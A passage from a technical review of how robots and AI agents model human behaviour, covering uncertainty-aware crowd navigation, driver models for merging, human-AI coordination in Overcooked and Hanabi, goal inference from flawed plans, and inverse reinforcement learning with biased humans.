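| As extra information | 5.9% | 23.0% | 16.9% | 13.4 s |
| As extra information, with a limit on entering uncertain areas | 2.9% | 12.8% | 5.7% | 17.5 s |

Giving the robot estimates of how uncertain its forecasts were helped little among rushing people. Training it to stay out of the uncertain areas helped much more, but made its trips about a third longer. Even with this training, rushing people raised its collision rate more than fourfold. Yao and colleagues say that their method reduces such losses but does not eliminate them.

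### People who react to the robot

Fisac and colleagues assume that the walker ignores the drone. They argue that this is realistic for small drones meant to keep out of people's way, and that anyone who does react will usually avoid the drone, which only makes the flight safer. The recorded walkers in their main test could not react, so the test provides no evidence about how reactions affect safety. Lu and colleagues found in experiments with real people and a moving robot that people often adjusted to the robot, which made them harder to predict. Attempts to avoid a collision can also fail, as when two people meeting in a corridor step aside in the same direction.

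*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that people move differently when a robot changes its plan, so prediction sets calibrated under the old plan lose their guarantee. It proposes simulating how people would respond to each new plan and recomputing the sets from the simulation. The reliability of the new sets is limited by how accurately the simulation predicts people's responses.

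In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) show that fixed sets can fail badly. They simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, and gave the car a predictor that ignored this reaction. Sets designed to contain the pedestrian's path 90 per cent of the time almost never did. These misses did not put the pedestrian in danger, because he left the set by backing away from the car.

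Their own method starts the car with a very wide safety margin, collects data on how people respond, and then changes the car's plan slightly. Before each change, the software widens the margin by the most that the change could alter people's movements. In the simulation, this kept the sets at their 90 per cent target while the margin shrank to about 0.78 metres, compared with 0.54 metres for the fixed sets that failed. The guarantee covers every round of driving, with 95 per cent confidence that the data from the previous round were not misleading.

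It depends on a known limit to how strongly people respond, so that a small change in the car's plan can cause only a proportionately small change in their movements. That limit is plausible for someone who is watching the car and gradually gives way. It may fail for a pedestrian who looks up from a phone, sees the car and jumps back, because a change of a few centimetres in the car's plan can determine whether they notice it.

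## Robots whose human partners do not plan as assumed

The drone that lost confidence in its model could fly further from the walker. A car merging into a busy lane can't keep its distance in this way because it needs another driver to make room, and a kitchen robot needs the second cook to do part of the work. Two studies from 2019 tested such machines with wrong models of their partners, and the results seem to conflict. In simulated traffic, a wrong theory of the other driver still worked well, but in a cooking game, agents that expected a near-perfect partner did badly with people.

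### Merging in front of another driver

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) simulated an automated car on a three-lane road. The car starts in the middle lane, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. Another driver approaches from behind in the middle or left lane. The car gets the most reward by moving into the left lane in front of this driver, who then has to slow down. If the car doesn't predict that the driver will slow down, it waits and merges behind.

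One version of the car used a theory of mind, which assumed that the driver plans five steps ahead and cares about avoiding other cars, keeping to the lane, staying on the road, getting ahead and driving smoothly. It also assumed, implausibly, that the driver knows the car's plan. Inverse reinforcement learning supplied the weight of each concern. The other version used a black box, a neural network that, like learned pedestrian predictors, predicts actions without assuming any goals. Both versions started with recordings of the driver alone on the road.

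At first, the simulated driver behaved exactly as the theory assumed. The theory-of-mind car merged in front of the driver before it had any data on how the driver reacts to other cars, because it predicted that a driver who wants to avoid collisions would brake for a car that cuts in. The car that used the network waited, because the network's forecast hardly depended on what the car planned to do.

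More data did not always help the network. Recordings of the driver near a car moving at constant speed contained only mild reactions. When the car gathered its own data, it always waited, so the data included no examples of the driver making room. The network improved only when Swamy and colleagues added examples of a car controlled with advance knowledge of how the driver would respond. Even then, it needed about ten times as much data as the theory of mind. A method that learned to drive by trial and error, without predicting the other driver, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse.

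### Drivers who break the theory

Swamy and colleagues then altered the driver. The last column of this table compares the two versions when they had trained only with the original driver:

| Driver | What changed | Result without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Plans one step ahead | Theory of mind did better |
| Panicking | Accelerates and turns less sharply, and stops if a car is less than two car lengths behind | Theory of mind did better |
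| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars outside a narrow cone | Theory of mind did better |
| Aggressive | Wants to be in front of the automated car | Theory of mind did better |
| Over-cautious | Swerves away if the car angles slightly towards the driver's lane | Both did about as well as before |
| Protective of blind spots | Dislikes having a car there | Both did about as well as before |

The driver with the obstructed view resembles a distracted person, the short-sighted and panicking drivers resemble impaired people, and the aggressive driver resembles an atypical person.

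When both versions also trained with the altered drivers, the theory of mind did better at first in every case. With enough data, the network matched it for most drivers but never did better.

The car did well with this theory even though the theory predicted the drivers poorly. It predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down much more than he did. The car's planner looked only a few steps ahead, and merging in front of an aggressive driver wasn't worthwhile over such a short stretch, so a car with an accurate forecast waited. The wrong forecast made the car merge, which scored higher over the whole drive. The short-sighted and panicking drivers were slow, so merging in front of them was even easier than with the original driver, and the prediction errors did no harm.

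The advantage therefore depends on the task. Swamy and colleagues expect a black box to do better in general if it has enough of the right data, and they warn that in other tasks a wrong theory could combine badly with a short-sighted planner. In an earlier version of their task, the car approached a driver from behind to make him move over. Almost any forecast, even a random one, led to the right plan, so a theory of mind could add little. The theory-of-mind car would also have waited at first if the early recordings had given no weight to avoiding collisions.

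The scores are weak evidence of safety on real roads. The reward function favours progress, so a car can earn reward by forcing its way in front of an aggressive driver. The car started in front of the driver with the obstructed view, and a car merging from his blind spot would be a harder test.

### Cooks who expect a copy of themselves

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version of Overcooked that most later studies use. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns the pair 20 points. The study used five small kitchens. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a central counter and block each other if they go in opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone.

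The usual way to train a game-playing agent is self-play, in which it plays with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistakes only help the agent. Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to show how competition differs from cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects the human to make the best choice, which would earn 8 points, but gets only 1 when the human chooses differently.

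The models of people were networks trained to copy players' moves in recordings of about 16 games between pairs of humans in each kitchen. A network trained on half of the recordings served as the training partner for a new agent, and a network trained on the other half stood in for a person in the tests.

Self-play agents scored well with their own copies and far worse with the stand-in. The stand-in's weaker cooking explains only part of the drop, because an agent that had trained with the same stand-in scored much higher. The agent trained with the other human model came closer to that score. With 60 real people, this agent beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

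Those habits were often rigid. In one kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one. If a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In Coordination Ring, agents usually expected everyone to walk in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

The study provides less evidence about very weak or uncooperative partners. Carroll and colleagues excluded recordings in which two people together scored less than roughly what one could alone. They also excluded 41 games with real people, mostly because the players seemed to be testing the agent or getting in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance.

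*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared such models of humans with human players and found that the models also did not cover all the ways people divide the work. An inaccurate model can do harm. When Carroll and colleagues had a planning agent use one learned model to predict a second learned model, the agent often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing.

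### A weaker partner or a different convention

A partner who fills the bottom pot or walks anticlockwise may be as good a cook as the agent but follow a different convention, a way of working that succeeds only if both partners choose it. A less able partner is slow or makes mistakes under any convention. Both kinds of partner lower the score and look irrational to an agent that expects one particular plan.

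With the Boltzmann model, an agent can also mistake a partner who follows a different plan for one who acts at random. Suppose the agent expects its partner to walk clockwise, but the partner takes four steps anticlockwise. If clockwise is the only plan in the model, the best-fitting β is zero. The agent then predicts that the partner is equally likely to step in either direction, even though the partner always walks anticlockwise.

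An agent that considers both explanations can do better. Suppose it starts with a 90 per cent probability that the partner is a beginner who picks directions at random, and a 10 per cent probability that the partner is an expert who goes anticlockwise 98 per cent of the time. After the four steps, the probability of an expert rises to 62 per cent. The agent should turn around if the partner is an expert, but leave more room and do more of the work itself if the partner is a beginner.

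Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, designed their training partners to cover both cases. They trained 32 agents separately in self-play, so that these could arrive at different conventions. They also kept an untrained and a half-trained version of each, to serve as bad and mediocre cooks. A final agent then learned to work with all 96, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. The table shows the average number of soups per game, with and without the weaker versions in training:

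| Test partner | Trained with weak and skilled partners | Trained with skilled partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Experience with many conventions was clearly not enough to prepare an agent for an unskilled partner. In a study with 114 people, the agent trained with weaker partners again scored higher than the one trained without them. It also outscored agents trained in self-play or with a model of human play, and people preferred it.

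Chess is a clearer example of a gap in ability. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) paired strong engines with weaker ones in team versions of the game. Engines built to find near-optimal moves were poor partners because their designers had not allowed for teammates who might fail to follow up correctly. Agents designed for weaker teammates did better in these games, although they were worse at ordinary chess.

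### Failures caused by unfamiliar situations

Carroll and colleagues had considered another explanation for their results, that training with a clumsy human model might help simply because it puts the agent in more varied situations, whether or not the model resembles people. They thought this unlikely, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that this explanation accounts for much of the problem.

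Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents in each kitchen and paired them with one another. The agents had all learned by the same method, so a gap in ability was not the main problem. The researchers then trained ten more agents that also played only with their own copies, but started their games from situations that pairs of separately trained agents had reached.

| Kitchen | Usual training: with a copy | Usual training: with a stranger | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: with a stranger |
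|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts nearly removed the gap between strangers and copies in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, strangers still scored 71 points less, possibly because some agents preferred to walk clockwise and others anticlockwise. Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the failures in the original game to unfamiliar situations. That seems right for two of the three difficult kitchens but less certain for Coordination Ring.

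This also complicates the results of Strouse and colleagues. Half-trained cooks leave onions and dishes in odd places, so practising with them teaches an agent to handle unusual kitchens as well as weak partners. Because most of the varied self-play agents were skilled, the higher scores with them suggest that learning to handle unusual kitchens was part of the benefit.

### Training with varied and imperfect partners

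Later work has made the training partners more varied. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans* gives them hidden preferences, so the agent also trains with partners who aren't only trying to maximise the score. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) uses deliberately suboptimal partners and reports better teamwork and fewer collisions with real people.

A large number of training partners does not guarantee variety. In *PopGen* (2026), the partners generated by self-play and Fictitious Co-Play mostly specialised in fetching onions, and the agents trained with them scored zero with the worst test partners. Larger and more diverse groups of training partners raised this worst-case score.

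In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) kept self-play but varied the kitchens in which the agent trained. When tested with 80 people in two kitchens it had not seen, the agent scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had trained in those same kitchens and added randomness to the partner's actions. People nevertheless rated the new agent as better to work with, and it collided with them less often.

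The agent probably scored lower partly because it adapted so readily. An agent that always follows its partner loses no points when the partner's convention is as good as its own, but it loses points when the partner's plan is bad.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in varied kitchens with partners at several stages of training. The agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like after the next move, which requires some expectation of what the partner will do. In games with 73 people, it scored higher than five other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and the method of Jha and colleagues, but it was not compared with E3T.

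The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. When it had an onion and a choice of two pots, it tended to use the nearer one if the partner was well trained and likely to add another onion there. With a less trained partner, it tended to choose the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup got made. Zhang and colleagues could estimate a partner's stage of training from the network's internal state, and the estimate became more accurate as the game went on. For human players, the estimate only loosely matched how experienced they said they were.

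### Agreeing on signals

Gessler and colleagues also designed kitchens in which conventions matter more. In some, only one cook can see which recipe to make and must let the other know. Self-play agents invent private signals that mean nothing to a stranger, such as putting a certain ingredient on the counter. In one of these kitchens, the cooks can learn only from whether a delivery succeeds. Self-play agents there averaged 145 points with copies of themselves and −81 with strangers, because wrong dishes lose points. None of the methods tested in 2025 came close to solving this kitchen.

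AI systems that write and test their own code have since nearly closed the gap. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked language models to write programs that would play well with independently written partners. In the same kitchen, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with copies of themselves and 172 with programs from separate runs. Some programs established a signal during the game and changed it if the partner didn't follow. Programs by different models also worked well together.

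A convention can also be explained in words. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, Chirra and colleagues paired the programs with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. Fable's programs averaged 14.9 points without instructions and 20.3 when Fable was given a description of the conventions. The bot scores 21.1 when paired with a copy of itself.

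These results are strong for partners who are competent but follow other conventions. They provide much less evidence about weak partners, because the programs played mainly with each other and with capable bots. Models trained on similar text may also share habits that help them coordinate. But memorised solutions probably aren't the main explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and its programs still did far better with strangers than the earlier methods.

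### A partner who cannot see the robot

A skilled partner who follows the same convention may still miss what the robot is doing. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025) adapted Overcooked to study this. Its robot plans around what the person can see and moves into view when the person needs to know something.

*In View or Out of View?* (2026) tested a similar idea with people whose view of the game was partly masked. They completed an average of 11.75 subtasks with a robot that tried to stay in view and 3.17 with one that ignored what they could see. In a driving task, however, staying out of sight could help, because the robot's vehicles often sped up to get out of view and left the road clear for the person.

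## Recognising a goal when the plan fails

A robot meant to help people has to recognise what they want even when they are failing to get it. Someone who has locked himself out of his house still wants to get in. Inferring goals by inverse planning works badly in such cases if the observer assumes that people's plans would work. Newer models allow for particular kinds of mistake, and some are designed to estimate the limitation that causes them, such as what a person overlooks or how quickly he forgets.

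### How people judge goals from movement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether inverse planning matches the way people judge goals. They told volunteers that a dot moving through a simple maze was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations that stopped partway, and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In the second, another 16 saw the longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal up to four times and then predicted its route from a new starting point.

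All the models used the Boltzmann formula, but they made different assumptions about goals. The table shows how closely each one's answers correlated with people's, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Assumption about the goal | Judging during the walk | Judging an earlier moment | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
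| There may be a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is wherever the last step points | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

A crude rule based on the last step scored 0.96, so the 0.97 is less impressive than it looks. On most paths, any reasonable method gives the same answer. The harder animations are more informative. In one maze, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to goal B. When the alien walked around the wall instead, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B. The last-step rule missed this because the latest steps fitted both goals. When the alien then turned towards B, people switched to B, but the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability.

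The fixed-goal model can explain a detour only as noise, so it fitted people's judgements best with a low β of 0.5. When the model allowed the goal to change, the best β was 2. In the kerb example, a walker takes the right step 73 per cent of the time when β is 0.5 and 98 per cent of the time when it is 2. Much of the apparent randomness arose because the first model could not represent a change of goal.

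None of these aliens could fail, however. Whatever wrong turn they took, they could always walk back.

### The wrong door

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced Doors, Keys & Gems, a puzzle in which an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so an agent that uses one too early can permanently lose access to the gem it wants.

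Alanqary, Lin and colleagues used the puzzle in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021). In their main example, the agent wants the red gem, which is behind more than one door. It should collect two more keys first, but at the eighth step it uses a key on the first door, then gets stuck at the second.

People watching the agent named the red gem as its goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never get it. In an observer program based on the Boltzmann model, the probability for red instead fell at that step and the probability for yellow rose, because yellow was now the only gem the agent could reach without a key.

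A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the program considers only red and yellow as goals, and starts by giving them equal probability. An agent that wants red can still reach it in 20 steps by fetching the other keys. If it opens the door now, it can never reach red, which the program scores as 100 steps. For an agent that wants yellow, opening the door wastes two steps. With β at 0.1, the Boltzmann formula gives an agent that wants red a 0.03 per cent chance of opening the door, and an agent that wants yellow a 45 per cent chance. After the door opens, the probability that the agent wants red is below 0.1 per cent.

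Changing β cannot fix this. The probability of red stays at 50 per cent when β = 0 and falls at any higher value, because opening the door is always a worse mistake for an agent that wants red.

People seem to assume that the agent has not thought that far ahead. An agent that wants yellow has no reason to touch the door, while one that wants red might open it because the red gem lies in that direction. If half of the agents that want red open the door through such short-sighted planning, and 5 per cent of those that want yellow open it by accident, the probability that the agent wants red rises to 91 per cent.

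### Mistakes in goals, plans and actions

The model that Alanqary and colleagues propose lets an agent go wrong in three separate places.

An agent with a mistaken goal has temporarily confused its real goal with a similar one. At each step, there is a small chance that the agent makes this mistake, or notices it and switches back. Someone spelling "fiery" with lettered blocks may build "firey" for a while without ever wanting a different word.

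Mistaken plans come from limited thinking. The agent searches for a route by examining possible situations one at a time, but stops when it has used up a randomly drawn budget, which is seldom very small or very large. It then carries out the partial plan it has found, and plans again when that runs out or something unexpected happens. Which situation it examines next is also partly random:

P(examining a situation next) is proportional to exp(−(steps needed to get there + estimated steps from there to the goal) ÷ λ)

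This applies the Boltzmann formula again, this time to what the agent thinks about instead of what it does. A higher λ makes the search more erratic. In Doors, Keys & Gems, the estimate of the remaining steps doesn't account for doors, so a short search can easily end just past the first door without reaching the second.

A mistaken action is a slip in carrying out the plan. With a small probability, the agent does something it did not intend, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

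Separating plans from actions matters because one bad plan can cause many wrong actions in a row. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves the house without keys. Turning back after one step looks like a slip, but walking all the way to the bus stop looks like a failure to plan. If slips are independent and happen 5 per cent of the time, the probability of ten in a row is about one in ten trillion, whereas a single bad plan explains all ten steps. The ordinary Boltzmann model cannot represent a bad plan, which is also why it kept predicting that Laidlaw and Dragan's commuter would switch to the best route.

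Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found a similar problem with an agent that turned back to fetch a forgotten key. Their Boltzmann observer kept rating the wrong gem as the more likely goal, because that model treats backtracking as fairly ordinary noise. Across ten animations, six of which showed detours or failures, eight people's judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of an observer that allowed for limited planning and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann observer. Eight people is a small sample, so Alanqary and colleagues' larger experiments are a better test.

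### What happens without each kind of mistake

In their first experiment, Alanqary and colleagues recruited 20 people and analysed the answers of 18. Each person watched 16 animations of Doors, Keys & Gems. Some agents made no mistakes, some locked themselves out, some had to go back for keys, and some took a few false steps. The animations paused at chosen moments so that people could select the gem or gems they thought the agent was most likely to want. The model in this experiment included only mistakes in plans and actions, because wanting a gem is too simple a goal for an agent to confuse with another.

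The second experiment used Block Words, in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The analysis included 27 of the 32 people recruited, each of whom saw ten of 16 animations. In one, the agent meant to spell "cower" but built "cwoer". People recognised the word as soon as all its letters were in the tower. The Boltzmann observer assigned "cower" and "power" equal probability until the agent placed the last block of the corrected word. One likely reason is that, for either word, the agent has to take off three blocks and put the W and the O back in the right order before adding a C or a P.

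The full model's answers correlated with people's at 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.89 in the second. Alanqary and colleagues fitted each model's settings separately to each animation, and this flexibility makes every model in the comparison look better. They also tested the effect of removing one kind of mistake at a time.

Leaving mistaken plans out of the model made it fit people's judgements much worse when agents in the gem puzzle locked themselves out or had to turn back. Leaving out mistaken actions made it much worse on false steps, and in Block Words this version was the worst model for every kind of animation. The version without mistaken goals fitted the misspellings less well.

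When agents in the gem puzzle made only slips, models that allowed only for slips did slightly better than the full model. In Block Words, the plain Boltzmann observer matched people well even when agents planned badly, probably because those agents had to undo only one or two moves, which are easily mistaken for slips. The evidence for modelling plans separately therefore comes mainly from mistakes that last several steps or can't be undone.

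These correlations measure agreement with people, and people can be wrong about goals too. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, had 47 people watch an agent collect parts and guess which product it would build. There were several ways to build each one. Full inverse planning correlated with their guesses at 0.77, and a model that favours plans an observer can easily foresee correlated at 0.92. Full inverse planning tended to match people less well when the agent had more parts left to collect, probably because people could not consider all the options. A robot that copies human judgement would copy this bias. That may help it predict how people will interpret its movements, but it would not help it predict what those people will do next.

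Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested how accurately their program identified goals. When people controlled the agent, the program ranked the correct gem first 79 per cent of the time after three-quarters of a walk, about as often as with simulated agents. In Block Words it was right 73 per cent of the time with people, compared with 87 per cent for simulated agents that planned exactly as the program assumed. Accuracy fell to 43 per cent when the simulated agents used a cruder way of judging their progress. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of such losses to behaviour that is too random to interpret.

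### Estimating what a driver overlooked

The models so far assume that the agent sees the whole maze. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, instead ask which objects a driver has left out. In their model, a driver forms a simplified mental picture that contains only some of the objects on the road, and then drives as well as possible for that picture:

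P(picture) is proportional to exp(reward from driving by that picture − number of objects in it + bias)

The reward is what the driver would get on the real road, so the model favours pictures that include whatever matters. The bias covers habits of attention. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice. To estimate the biases, a program calculates how likely the observed driving would be under every possible picture and searches for the biases that make the whole record most probable.

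Banerjee and colleagues first tested this in a small grid world with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases and gave the program 125 drives from each. It recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but the bias about parked cars much less accurately. A driver who hit a parked car lost 100 points and the chance to earn 100 more at the goal, while the biases ranged only from −50 to 50 points per object. The penalty often outweighed the bias, so drivers with quite different biases steered around the cars in the same way.

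A bias that never changes what a driver does doesn't make a forecast less accurate. The greater worry is the underlying assumption that drivers tend to notice things because missing them would have bad consequences. A driver reading a message can miss the car in front, however dangerous that is, and the model can represent this only as a very strong bias against seeing cars.

In another test, the driver did not know about the ice, and the researchers fitted inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to 100 of his drives. IRL assumes that he knows about the ice, so it could only explain his route by a liking for ice, random choices or a lack of concern for the future. Even when the researchers let all three vary, the simulated driver was too erratic and sometimes missed the goal. It also mostly used one of the two icy patches, while the real driver used both about equally. In this case, the driver's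 behaviour was enough to distinguish ignorance of the ice from a liking for it, partly because the program was given the rewards for cones, cars and the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to do this in general.

The larger test used ten scenes from Waymo's published recordings, which included merging, yielding and lane changes. In each scene, a trained program drove one car and could see only one other vehicle at a time, while the other vehicles moved as they had in the recordings. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 such drivers, whose biases concerned the direction and movement of the vehicle they noticed. They report that the method needed at least 80 nine-second drives, or 12 minutes of driving, to recover these biases reliably.

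Both tests used simulated drivers, which kept the same picture for the whole drive, whereas a person with a phone looks up and down. Twelve minutes is a reasonable time for a car to learn about its own driver, but Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg only 5.6 seconds before hitting her.

### Estimating how fast someone forgets

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who act sensibly on mistaken beliefs caused by poor memory. The simulated agent starts in a corridor. An object in a room below the corridor, such as a ball, shows which of two exits to take. At every step, each of the agent's memories of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing.

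The agent learned by trial and error to adapt to how often it forgot. With perfect memory, it looked once and went to the right exit. With a 40 per cent chance of forgetting at each step, it lingered to look more than once, since a single memory would survive five steps only 8 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent it sometimes walked back to check again, and at 100 per cent it guessed without looking. To an observer who assumes perfect memory, the lingering and the walks back look pointless.

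Zhu and colleagues' program uses an agent's movements to estimate its rate of forgetting and its current beliefs. They tested it on simulated agents with 11 rates of forgetting, from 0 to 100 per cent. The error in the estimated rate had fallen by 90 per cent after 45 steps, and was less than one percentage point on average after 100. In one run with a true rate of 40 per cent, the program could not distinguish between 40 and 60 per cent for a while, because agents with either rate behaved alike.

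They also built an assistant that used these estimates. It rarely interrupted agents with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones which way to go, because they would immediately forget a reminder.

This accuracy is a best case, because the program knew the maze, how memories fade and how an agent with each forgetting rate would behave, and had to infer only the rate. The agents also knew how bad their memories were. A person who overestimates his memory would walk to the wrong exit without going back to check, and the program could mistake him for someone with a good memory and bad luck, or for someone with no memory at all.

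### What the extra explanations cost

Each kind of mistake that a model allows for gives the observer another way to explain the same action. The tower "cwoer" could be a misspelled "cower", or a misspelled "power" if the agent also picked up a C instead of a P. If the two words were equally likely at the start and that extra mistake has a probability of 5 per cent, the observer can be 95 per cent sure of "cower". If the designer sets the probability at 30 per cent, the observer can be only 77 per cent sure. Allowing for too many mistakes therefore makes actions less informative, but allowing for too few can lead the observer to rule out the agent's real goal when its plan fails.

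Goals can multiply in the same way. Baker and colleagues point out that an observer can fit any path perfectly by supposing enough stops along it. Bayes' rule guards against this if complicated goals start with a lower probability, because the observer then needs stronger evidence to believe in a stop. People in their third experiment behaved much like this, and were more inclined to believe in a stop when the detour was long and when the alien passed through the same place from different starting points. A car that passes a pedestrian once sees only one path, so it can't compare paths from different starting points.

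Allowing for mistakes can make a predictor worse with atypical people. The teenager fetching a glove from the gutter has a goal that is missing from the predictor's list. A program that allows for slips and bad plans can explain his steps as a clumsy walk to the shop, and remain confident when it should be uncertain. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses part of this problem in Block Words by having the observer generate new goals as it watches. When the agent stacks an I on an N, for instance, the observer adds "pink" to its list. This works for words, where a dictionary limits the possibilities, but nothing similar limits the goals people might have on a street.

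The effect on speed depends on the size of the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues timed their observer, which allows for mistaken plans, against a Boltzmann observer that had to work out the value of every situation in advance:

| Puzzle | Possible situations | Limited planning: start-up | Limited planning: each step | Boltzmann: start-up | Boltzmann: each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 125 | 13 s | 1.8 s | 2.2 s | under 0.01 s |
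| Doors, Keys & Gems | about 100,000 | 3.3 s | 0.7 s | 3,326 s | 0.12 s |
| Block Words | about 100,000 | 21 s | 2.5 s | 687 s | 0.27 s |

Following an agent's thinking is slower at every step, because the program has to track many possible plans and extend those that run out. But when the agent plans only a little way ahead, the observer doesn't have to plan all the way to the end either. In Doors, Keys & Gems, the Boltzmann observer still hadn't properly finished its preparations after 55 minutes. In the small taxi puzzle, the simpler model was faster throughout.

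Allowing for more kinds of mistake takes more computation. "Cower" alone has 119 misspellings that use the same five letters, and the agent could be aiming for any of them at a given moment. For the Waymo scenes, Banerjee and colleagues needed an hour on a graphics processor to evaluate 166 mental pictures, each with a single vehicle. A scene with 15 vehicles has 15 such pictures. If the driver may notice any combination of the vehicles, there are 32,768 pictures, which would take about eight days to evaluate at the same rate. Zhu and colleagues avoid a similar increase by tracking a sample of possible memories instead of all of them, and by working out beforehand how each kind of agent would act.

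Designers don't always think the extra detail is worth this effort. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from descriptions in ordinary language, went back to the Boltzmann model. The paper acknowledges that the model leaves out the kinds of mistake that Alanqary and colleagues describe, but notes that it is widely used and can handle unsystematic departures from the best plan.

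## Inferring the preferences of a short-sighted person

A robot that runs errands for someone needs to know what they want, and how much, because it will have to choose in places where it has never watched them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates these preferences from behaviour, usually with the Boltzmann model, in which mistakes are random. But people often depart from the best plan systematically, for example because they plan only a few steps ahead, believe something false or give in to temptation. The model is then misspecified, meaning it does not match the process that produced the behaviour.

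### A reward beyond the fourth step

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much harm this does. They used simulated people, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check an answer. One test environment is a frozen lake laid out as a five-by-five grid. Two squares hold rewards worth between 0 and 4 points each, and falling into a hole loses 10 points. The ice is slippery, so a fifth of steps go off to one side.

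In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the nearer of two rewards because the other is more than four steps away. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model assumes that the person compared the two, so infers that the far reward can't be worth much more than the near one.

A simplified version without ice or holes shows how large the mistake can get. Suppose the observer knows that the near reward is worth 2 points, and considers values of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally likely for the far one, which is really worth 4. With β at 1, the Boltzmann formula gives a person a 12 per cent chance of choosing the near reward if the far one is worth 4, and an 88 per cent chance if it is worth nothing. The short-sighted person chooses the near one every time:

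| Walks to the near reward | Probability that the far reward is worth 4 | Average estimate of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2 in a billion | 0.1 |

A robot that could carry the person to either reward would then choose the wrong one. The error would be worse if the observer also estimated β, because the person's perfectly consistent choices would suggest a high β. An observer who knew about the four-step limit would learn nothing about the far reward from these walks and would leave its probability at 20 per cent.

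Chan and colleagues scored observers by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function. In the simplified example, the log loss rises from 1.6 before the first walk to 10.4 after the fifth, so the observer would have done better not watching. Chan and colleagues also simulated people with eight kinds of bias in 20 small, randomly generated environments with 64 possible reward functions. When the observer assumed the Boltzmann model for people with other biases, its log loss could end up worse than if it had kept its starting probabilities. This increase in log loss was far larger than the differences between biases when the observer had the correct model.

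An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model. An observer that mistook a sharp cut-off after a few steps for a gradual fading of later rewards, or the reverse, also did better. But an approximate model doesn't always help. If the far reward in the simplified example is six steps away, an observer that assumes a five-step limit makes no mistake, while one that assumes a seven-step limit makes the same mistake as before.

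### When a bias reveals more than good planning

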